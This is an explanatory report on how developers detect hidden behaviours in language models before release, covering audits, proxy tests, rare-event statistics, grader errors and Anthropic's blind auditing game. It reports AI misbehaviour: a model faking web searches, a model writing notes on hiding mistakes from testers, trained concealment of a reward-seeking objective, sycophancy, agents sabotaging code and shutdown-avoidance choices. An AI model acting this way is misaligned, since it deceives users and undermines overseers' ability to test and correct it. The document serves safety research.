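# Finding hidden behaviours in AI models before release, and when cheap proxy tests can replace full audits

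## What is being looked for, and what an audit and a proxy test are

Developers test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, before releasing them. Some tests measure what a model can do, and others look for unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, invented results or actions outside the task. A model can pass all of these tests and still have an unwanted tendency. Researchers address this problem with audits, which are long, open-ended investigations, and proxy tests, which are short measurements used in place of something that takes more resources.

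OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a habit of this kind. It could use a browser tool to search the web, and in some conversations it used the tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "calculator hacking". A test that marks only the final answer could easily miss it, because the answer may well be right. To detect it, a tester has to compare what the model did with what it led the user to believe. In a later model, GPT-5.4, the habit appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 replies, so a test of 1,000 ordinary prompts would have about a 70% chance of containing no cases.

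### Dispositions and capabilities

Calculator hacking is a disposition, something a model tends to do in a given kind of situation. A capability is something it can do. GPT-5.1 could search the web, but in these conversations it tended not to search and to act as though it had.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain why the usual mathematics of capability tests does not carry over to dispositions (their word is "propensities"). In standard test theory the chance of success on a task is P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the subject's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a disposition, too much and too little can both do harm. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of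 $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance is worth most on average, at $15, but a reckless model takes the long shot and a timid one takes the $10. So the researchers multiply two curves, one rising and one falling:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the disposition, l and u are the ends of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. The researchers pushed six families of models towards either extreme on traits such as risk aversion, and used easy questions so that a wrong answer would reflect the tendency rather than a lack of skill. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and dispositions and capabilities together predicted results better than either alone.

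Another way to separate the two is to make skill irrelevant to the choice. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) give a model two simulated tools, tell it that either would finish the job, and explicitly warn it against the harmful one. The safe tool then returns an error whenever the model calls it, and the researchers add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% for choosing the harmful tool. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocuous name, although its function and the warning stayed the same. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, where the safe route usually works. But they show that the measured strength of a disposition depends on the situation as well as the model, so a slight change to the test may produce a very different figure.

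### Why a behaviour stays hidden

A hidden behaviour is a tendency that the tests in use do not reveal. It may be rare, it may appear only in a context that nobody tested, or the model may conceal it.

A test can miss a rare behaviour because its sample is too small. Williams and colleagues, who test new models by replaying real conversations, give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million has roughly a one-in-ten chance of including it.

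The missing context is harder to deal with, because more tests of the same sort do not help. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of recipes. One in five was a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The researchers then asked general questions unrelated to recipes, each in an ordinary version and a marine-themed one, and sampled 100 answers to each question. The ordinary versions drew no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. But 8.7% of answers were misaligned when a remark about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when a question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry. The feature that brings out a hidden behaviour, here the mention of fish or the sea,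 is called its trigger. The model did as well on a public test of truthfulness as it had before the fine-tuning, and a tester who had not seen the recipes would have had no reason to bring up fishing.

Concealment worries safety researchers most, because a model that conceals a behaviour can defeat a test that covers the right context. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a deliberate case, in which the company's researchers trained a model to chase high scores from an automated judge and never to admit the motive. OpenAI has reported concealment that nobody planned. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model repeatedly wrote instructions during training for its future iterations on how to hide mistakes from testers. A model may also behave better while it recognises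 that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

### Where unwanted dispositions come in

To train a model, developers first collect an immense amount of text from across the internet and filter out harmful material and duplicates, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict this text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The resulting model can continue any passage but is not yet a useful assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next two stages. The developer first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and each update makes highly rated responses more likely.

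Unwanted dispositions can enter at any of these steps, for instance through bad examples in the data, and good examples around them may only hide the problem. In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of computer code containing security flaws and ordinary helpful chat. Even when the flawed code made up 90% of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. When they told the model to format its answers as Python code, a mix with only 20% flawed code led to misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. They also trained models on the flawed code first and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples, and these models too looked fine on standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt resembled code. The set-up is small and artificial, but it gives developers who clean up a model with further training a reason to doubt a clean result on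 the standard questions.

The other source of unwanted behaviour is the reward signals used in training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. The behaviour was neither rare nor concealed, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the technical name for such flattery.

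A disposition can also spread beyond the setting that produced it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example in which its models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The source was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Yet as the mentions increased in training under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. Users and employees noticed the habit, which OpenAI points out had not shown up as a drop in any test score.

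### What a full audit costs

In a full audit, people, AI agents or both conduct an open-ended search for undesired behaviours in a model. Auditors start with no more than suspicions and follow up whatever looks odd. In Anthropic's exercise, teams chatted with the model and listed its quirks, wrote the opening words of its answers to get it to reveal undesired behaviours, searched its training data and examined its internal computations.

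This work takes skilled people, and much of it requires access that only the developer can grant. Examining a model's internal computations requires its weights or a service that exposes those computations, and the only one of Anthropic's four teams that failed was the one without the training data. AI agents can do part of the work, but this takes computing power. OpenAI gives its auditor agents what it calls considerable compute so that they can alter a task, watch how the model responds and adapt the next attempt.

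Time is often the tightest limit. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade says outside evaluators usually get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model but received four, and it cut the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio was measuring capabilities, but an outside audit of behaviour has to fit into the same schedule. The expense also recurs, because each update to a model could introduce a new disposition, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year.

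### What a proxy test stands for

In a late-2026 post on how it measures alignment, or how far a model behaves as intended, OpenAI states that nobody can put a model into every environment it might encounter, "so we rely on proxies", meaning evaluations and observations in more constrained settings. In that sense, a full audit is also a proxy for how the model behaves in the world. In the narrower sense that matters for budgeting, a proxy test is a cheaper measurement that predicts either the result of a more expensive one or the model's behaviour after release.

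These two targets call for different evidence. A developer might use a fixed set of questions that runs in twenty minutes to predict what two weeks of auditing would conclude, and can check that prediction before release by running both on a few models. But a short test that agrees perfectly with the audit also misses whatever the audit misses, so if the auditors never mention fish, both will miss the poisoned recipes. People ultimately care about behaviour after release, and the particular behaviour in deployment that a proxy should warn of is its target risk. Evidence of that behaviour comes only once users have the model, and it covers only the failures that somebody detects.

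A proxy is also specific to the property it stands in for. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI treated its standard evaluations as a proxy for how useful the model was to its users. The evaluations may have been adequate for that, but they did not measure whether the model flattered users.

### Scoring a test against the truth

The result of any test can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, so a two-by-two table covers every case. In an invented example, 20 of 100 models have some behaviour, and a test either flags or passes each model.

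| | Has the behaviour | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 16 (caught) | 8 (false alarms) | 24 |
| Test passes the model | 4 (missed) | 72 (rightly cleared) | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of models with the behaviour that the test flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of models without the behaviour that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Each is calculated from one column of the table. Someone deciding on a release reads along a row instead, to see how likely a model with a given test result is to have the behaviour. That likelihood depends on how common the behaviour is. In the table, 16 of the 24 flagged models have it, or two in three. If only 2 models in 100 had it, the same test would flag on average 1.6 models with the behaviour and 9.8 without it, so about one flag in seven would be right.

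Most tests produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a model is flagged. With a lower threshold, the test in the example might catch 19 of the 20 models with the behaviour but raise 30 false alarms instead of 8. To compare tests without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. The 20 models with the behaviour and the 80 without it form 1,600 pairs. If the model with the behaviour scores higher in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would choose, so a test with a good AUROC can still catch few models at the false-alarm rate a developer can accept.

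The same measures apply to single outputs. The test is then often a grader, which is a language model or other classifier that labels each output as showing the behaviour or not.

### Planted models and control models

This arithmetic depends on knowing which column a model belongs in, and nobody knows that for a real model. If an audit finds nothing, there may have been nothing to find, or the auditors may have missed it.

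Researchers get around this with planted models, usually called "model organisms", which they deliberately train to have a known hidden behaviour. Anthropic explains that knowing the objective gives clear criteria for judging the auditors' answer. Its researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, which score responses during training, make 52 errors, all of them fictional. One was to give a recipe a higher score if it contained chocolate. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and found that it exploited others as well, which they take as evidence that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of tricks. They could then grade each team's report against the behaviour they had trained into the model.

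Planted models fill only the left-hand column. A test that flags every model has a sensitivity of 100% but is useless, and researchers need control models to reveal this. These are comparable models that the researchers believe don't have the behaviour. Because they can't be certain, a flag on a control model counts as a false alarm but may occasionally be a real discovery.

The weakness of planting a behaviour is that it may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. In Anthropic's exercise, a small portion of the training data explained what was wrong, and Anthropic warns that this may not be true outside the laboratory. Real cases with a known answer are better evidence, but there are few of them. Williams and colleagues found that their method would have caught calculator hacking before release, but they call this limited evidence of sensitivity because it rests on one fairly common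 behaviour.

Before a release, developers should first name the behaviour, the kind of use and the frequency that would matter, because OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy when it was not among the conditions for release. They should then work out how many trials a behaviour of that frequency requires, and search the model for triggers and for behaviours they did not name. Only then is there something definite for a proxy test to predict. They should check the proxy they choose against models with planted behaviours, control models and, where possible, behaviour after release, and check it again when the model, its training or its users change.

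## How many tests a rare behaviour needs

Before working out how many tests to run, developers have to write down the target risk, which consists of the behaviour, the context in which it matters, the rate they can tolerate and the number of uses they expect. Suppose a company is about to release an assistant with access to email. The behaviour is sending a message that the user neither asked for nor approved, and the context is any session in which the assistant can use a mailbox. The company expects 2 million such sessions in the first three months and decides it can tolerate 20 cases, so the tolerable rate is 1 in 100,000.

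The expected number of uses matters as much as the rate. If the company expected only 20,000 sessions, the same rate would mean about an 18% chance of at least one case. The description of the behaviour also has to be narrow enough that two people reading the same session would agree on whether it happened, or the count will depend on who reads the sessions.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that each test has a probability p of showing the behaviour and that the tests are independent. One test shows nothing with probability 1 − p, and n tests all show nothing with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore

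1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour has a rate of 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 tests will produce one case on average, but they have about a 37% chance of producing none. To have a 95% chance of seeing the once-in-10-million failure mentioned earlier, a developer would need about 30 million test conversations.

| True rate | Chance of a case in 1,000 tests | In 10,000 tests | In 1 million tests | Tests for a 95% chance |
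|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 30 million |

The same formula also gives an upper bound on the rate when tests find no cases. If the true rate p were high enough that (1 − p)^n fell below 0.05, n tests would show at least one case more than 95% of the time. At the boundary, n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. So when n tests show no case, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

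The email company therefore needs 300,000 clean sessions to support its limit of 1 in 100,000. If it stops after 10,000 clean sessions, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so 2 million sessions could still produce up to 600 unwanted messages. One unwanted message in the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would have to plan for about 475,000 sessions to tolerate one. It should fix the number of sessions in advance, because a tester who can stop whenever the results look good will pass too many models.

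Several responses to one prompt don't count as independent tests of the model. A language model normally picks each word at random, using probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next. Suppose two models both misbehave in 1 of every 10,000 uses. The first has that chance of misbehaving on every prompt, while the second always misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. A tester who collects 100 responses to each of 100 prompts has a 63% chance of seeing the first model misbehave, but only a 1% chance of seeing the second do so. Using many prompts with one response each is therefore a better way to estimate the overall rate.

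Sampling many responses to a particular prompt does show how risky that prompt is, which matters when a user can ask again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. The most probable response from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled responses was harmful for 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

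That experiment took more than 3 million responses per model. Plain sampling is expensive for developers too. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents a session, running 300,000 sessions to test for one behaviour in one context would cost $30,000. Testing for the failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would cost $3 million. To learn more from fewer responses, researchers have tried forecasting from the worst prompts, importance sampling and rare-event sampling.

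### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A prompt that has produced no bad response may still have a small probability of producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this probability the prompt's elicitation probability. They found that the highest values in a set of prompts grow predictably as the set gets larger, so a developer can measure them on, say, 1,000 prompts and estimate the highest value among 100,000.

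The method turns each prompt's probability r into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln r), which rises as r rises. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of prompts that score ψ or higher. Among 1,000 prompts, the top score goes with n = 1,000 and the tenth highest with n = 100. The slope a is negative because high scores are scarce. Solving for the score that one prompt in n will reach gives

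ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and the forecast probability for that prompt is r(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, and the researchers assume the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, in which the top of the distribution forms such a line.

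In an invented example, the worst of 1,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the tenth worst has a 1 in a million chance. Their scores are −2.22 and −2.63. The method fits a line to all ten of the worst prompts, but for simplicity this example uses only these two, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For n = 100,000, the formula gives ψ = −1.41, so r is about 0.017. The worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore forecast to produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, although none of the original 1,000 had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance.

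Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, written by a language model. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, on Claude models from 2024. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. But the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must often have missed by far more. Before a release, the dangerous kind of error is a forecast that is too low. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

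The researchers also tested the method on misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They then forecast how many system prompts would make the bad answer the more likely one, using test sets in which none did. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the bell curve. That is still a large error, but the forecasts may be accurate enough to tell a developer whether to expect ten cases or ten thousand. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended work.

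The method reduces the number of prompts needed more than the number of responses. Sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 responses, which is still too few to reveal a probability of 1 in a million. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing one harmful sentence in advance and calculating the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled full responses and looked for a telltale keyword. In that test, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

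### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues address this weakness with a cheaper way to measure the risk of a single prompt. They draw responses from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration by giving each response a weight. This is importance sampling, an old technique in statistics. For k responses x₁ to x_k, the estimate is

(1/k) · Σ h(x_i) · P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

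where h is 1 if the grader labels the response harmful and 0 if not, P is the probability that the original model would write that response, and Q is the probability that the altered copy would.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the altered copy does so half the time. In 500 draws from the copy, about 250 are harmful. If the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to write each of them, each gets a weight of 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. With 500 draws from the original model, a tester would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one harmful response.

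The researchers make the altered copy by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They compare the average activations for harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly remove that direction as the model writes. For flattery and invented facts, they add a direction instead. If the copy misbehaves too freely, it writes responses that the original almost never would, and a few responses with large weights can dominate the estimate. So the researchers blend the copy's word probabilities with the original's, and switch to the original alone after the opening words. They choose the settings on a tenth of the prompts and use them for the rest.

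On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted responses generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain ones. The researchers report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and can estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. They also tested it on 20 leading questions for sycophancy and 20 for invented facts. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

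The comparison is weakest at the lowest rates. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 plain responses contains about ten cases, and a 95% interval around that estimate runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. At 1 in 10,000, the sample contains one case on average, and the researchers left out requests for which plain sampling had found none. Some of their estimates are as low as a few in a trillion, which is too low to check by counting.

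Importance sampling also needs the model's weights, so most outside testers cannot use it on a commercial model. It assumes that the altered copy misbehaves in the same ways as the original. If the original has a failure that the copy almost never produces, the tester will probably miss it, and the estimate will probably be too low. The published tests cover single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering. The researchers explain how to extend the formula to longer conversations but have not tested it there.

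### Rare-event sampling

Rare-event sampling estimates a tiny probability as the product of several moderate ones. If 1 prompt in 10 passes a mild threshold, 1 in 10 of those passes a stricter one, and 1 in 10 of those shows the behaviour, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000. No step requires finding anything rarer than 1 in 10.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this using only prompts and responses, so outsiders can test commercial models. They point out that OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough. They studied responses that run on far too long and responses that repeat themselves endlessly, both of which waste computing power.

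In one test, they estimated how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, writes at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments). They generated 1,000 prompts from random numbers and kept the 100 that drew the longest responses, all of at least 878 tokens. They then made small changes to the random numbers behind these prompts, rejected any change that took the response below 878 tokens, and so built up a new set of 1,000. The top tenth of that set reached 1,719 tokens, and the top tenth of the next reached 8,118. In the last set, about a third of the prompts reached 20,000. The estimate is

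0.1^s · f/N

where s is the number of times the researchers kept the top tenth and f is the number of the N prompts in the last set that reached the target. Here it is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 responses. Plain sampling with 3,700 prompts would have found about one case on average, too few to give a useful estimate.

The researchers compared their method with plain sampling in four set-ups, and in each one the method's average over five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They don't claim that the method is accurate for rates too low to check this way. A more important limitation for a release decision is that the prompts were unlike anything a user would write. They were strings of 40 tokens, picked by a mathematical rule from a small language model's vocabulary. When the researchers switched to a different small model, the estimated rate of endless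 repetition in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B fell from 5% to 0.09%. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer their figures for comparing models under the same conditions, and they warn against reading them as rates after release.

The method also needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as response length, so that the sampler can approach the rare cases in steps. Sycophancy might work if a grader scores it from 0 to 100, but an assistant either sends the unapproved email or does not. The email company would have to invent an intermediate measure, such as how close the assistant came to sending the email, and higher scores on that measure might not lead to actual sends.

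Far lower rates can be estimated by searching inside the model. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often a model makes a particular token its top choice for the next word, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They fitted a statistical distribution to the model's activations and drew points from it, rather than changing prompts. They kept the points at which the target token came closest to being the top choice, varied them, and raised the threshold for keeping points step by step. The true rates were available because earlier researchers had run more than 4 billion random inputs through the same models. These models have only one to four layers and are tiny by current standards.

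Among the older methods, importance sampling over input text often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens, so it returned an estimate of zero. A quicker method that recombines parts of activations avoided zeros but overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method was closer to the truth on average, though its errors varied more from token to token. For a catastrophic behaviour, a developer might sensibly prefer a method that overestimates, and Parulekar and Liu show that the ranking of the methods changes when underestimates are penalised heavily. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety guarantee, because the fitted distribution may be wrong and some of the activations it yields may not correspond to any text.

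### Wrong prompts and missing triggers

All of these estimates carry over to release only if users write prompts similar to those in the tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on poisoned fish recipes and measured a misbehaviour rate of 8.7% for one prompt. Suppose a similar model misbehaves at that rate in conversations that mention fishing, and never otherwise. If 1 test conversation in 1,000 mentions fishing, the overall rate in testing is about 1 in 11,500. If a tackle shop then installs the model and half of its customers mention fishing, the rate there is about 1 in 23.

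Wording alone can make a similar difference. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For Phi-4, the estimated risk was 5 in a trillion when the request was for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 1.5 in 1,000 when it was for ways to "belittle someone based on their gender". Using 30% of the rephrased requests as a test set, the researchers could predict the worst-case risk among the other 70% fairly well, but both parts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment prompts from one source, and note that attackers adapt to a model and users find new applications for it.

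More calculation does not help if no prompt contains the trigger. If 1 conversation in 100,000 contains it, a set of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including it. Without the trigger, plain sampling finds no bad behaviour, and the rule of three correctly bounds the rate only for conversations that lack the trigger. A forecast from the ten worst prompts extends a smooth trend, so it cannot predict the sudden jump when a secret password switches a behaviour on. Importance sampling may produce the bad behaviour without the trigger, because the altered copy misbehaves more freely, but the weights then shrink its contribution to almost nothing. The resulting estimate is right for the prompts tested but does not cover an untested prompt that contains the trigger. Rare-event sampling changes the prompts as it goes and could in principle reach the trigger, but only if prompts close to it already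 raise the score, and half a password usually has no effect.

### When the grader's mistakes outnumber the real cases

Nobody can read a million responses, so a grader has to label them. An error rate that matters little for common behaviours can make an estimate for rare ones badly wrong. The next table shows what happens with a million responses, using invented figures for a grader that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses.

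| True rate | True cases | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The bottom two rows have almost the same total number of flags, 1,090 and 1,009, although the true rates differ by a factor of ten. A tester who treated the share of flagged responses as the true rate would report about 1 in 1,000 in both cases.

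Subtracting the expected false alarms works only if the tester knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. Suppose the tester measures it on 10,000 responses known to be harmless, and the grader wrongly flags ten. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 18 per 10,000, or 480 to 1,840 false alarms in a million responses, which is too wide a range for the tester to detect 90 true cases.

Methods that need fewer tests are just as vulnerable to false alarms. In a forecast from 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each, this grader would give about 95 harmless prompts at least one false alarm. The forecast uses only the ten highest values, and all ten could be mistakes. In the importance-sampling example, the altered copy writes a harmless response half as often as the original, so each harmless response has a weight of about 2. One false alarm among the 500 draws adds 2/500, or 0.004, to an estimate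 whose true value is 0.0001. A rare-event sampler that favours responses with high grader scores will also favour responses that the grader wrongly scores highly. Eshra and colleagues avoided this problem by counting tokens and repeated phrases, which needs no judgement.

People can read every flag when there are few. The email company could check 1,090 flagged sessions in a few days, and a stricter second grader could shorten the list first. When there are too many flags to read, the tester can correct the estimate using expert labels on a sample. To trust the grader without such checks, the company would want a false-alarm rate well below its tolerable rate of 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, just showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

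Reading the flags doesn't reveal the cases the grader missed. If the grader catches a share s of true cases, the upper bound after n clean tests rises from 3/n to 3/(s · n). With a grader that catches half, the email company needs 600,000 clean sessions instead of 300,000.

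## Searching for unknown behaviours by questioning the model

A tester can estimate how often a behaviour occurs only after somebody has described it and collected prompts that might bring it out. In a full audit, the auditors have to do both themselves. They spend most of their time questioning the model in different ways and reading its answers. In published exercises they often succeed, but their chances depend heavily on how the model acquired the behaviour, which the auditors of a real model don't know.

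### How auditors work

Auditors begin with hypotheses, which can come from how the model was trained, from the failures of earlier models, or from chatting with the new model and noting whatever looks odd. For example, the company that plans to release an assistant with access to email may have trained it with reward signals that favoured finished tasks. Auditors might then suspect that the assistant will send messages just to get a task finished.

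The auditors then vary the prompts, such as by changing the user's occupation or the language. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained for auditing practice, one of which gives researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. An auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic will not see this behaviour.

Auditors can also change the role in which the model writes. A language model continues text, and chat products use markers in the text to show when it is writing as the assistant. Training a model to hide something mostly affects what it writes in that role. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the assistant's answer and the model continues. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In text completion, it continues a passage that is not part of a conversation.

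Anthropic tried all three on its model with the hidden aim of pleasing reward models. With one prefilled opening, 11% of answers mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them. Text completion revealed information about the reward models' supposed errors in 11.4% of samples. User sampling did so in 1.2% of conversations, compared with 0.2% for the assistant's own turns. An auditor who reads a few hundred conversations can find this information even at the 1.2% rate.

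Some behaviours appear only when the model has something to act on, so auditors simulate situations. The email company might give its assistant an invented mailbox and an impatient manager. Usually another language model runs the simulation. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model expands a short instruction, called a seed, into a multi-turn conversation, playing the user and inventing the results of the target's tool calls. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models, working as autonomous agents in experimental scenarios, sabotaged code and assisted fraud. But according to *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests agents against simulated malicious users, existing auditor models either refuse to play such users or fail to get harmful results, so their estimates of catastrophic risk are too optimistic.

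Simulations produce more text than people can read, so a grader then sorts the transcripts. Petri's grader scores each conversation for how concerning and how bizarre it is, and the auditors read from the top of the list. A mild but systematic bias can rank near the bottom, where the auditors may not see it.

Finally, the auditors follow up what they find. If the assistant sent one unapproved email, for example, they rerun the conversation many times from just before that point to see how often it happens. They then change one detail at a time, such as the manager's tone or the wording of the task, until they know what the behaviour depends on. Without this step, they have only a single example, which isn't enough to build a proxy test.

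### Anthropic's blind auditing game

To see whether such an investigation works, Anthropic had four teams audit the model with the planted objective, without telling them what was wrong with it. Anthropic had planted the objective in three steps. First, it continued the model's pre-training on documents written by a language model. These included paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, and they presented the reward models' supposed errors as the findings of a fictional Oxford study. Next, it fine-tuned the model on answers that exploited most of these errors. Then it used reinforcement learning with a reward that simulated a reward model making those errors. To keep the objective hidden, Anthropic included among the fictional errors a tendency to give lower scores to answers that admit to flaws in training. During reinforcement learning, it also trained the model not to reveal the objective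 when asked questions meant to expose it.

The audit was planned to last about three days. Teams had to explain why the model ended its poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list other behaviours with the same cause. To pass, they had to trace the habit to errors in the reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors. Anyone who learned that the model knew about such errors could ask it to list them, so Anthropic measured how long it took to learn this.

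| Team | Access | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Found the objective |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 | Found the objective |
| 3 | The same, but without one tool for reading activations | 6 | 10 | Found the objective |
| 4 | Chat access through an interface, no training data | over 14 | over 70 | Failed |

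All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences they received (0.01%). One member of team 1 searched the model's activations for features linked to "potentially concerning behaviors" and found the documents in 90 minutes. Team 2 first catalogued odd behaviours by chatting with the model, then combined prefilling with activation tools. Team 3 only questioned the model, prefilling hundreds of answers with the start of a private note about what the assistant must not mention. It noticed that the answers repeatedly mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. It was about to search the training data for those terms when a fictional name that appeared in two places led it to the documents.

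The fastest result may be weaker evidence for activation tools than it seems. Anthropic later ran an ordinary semantic search over the training data, without using the audited model. When the query was team 1's own phrase, one of the invented documents ranked 20th.

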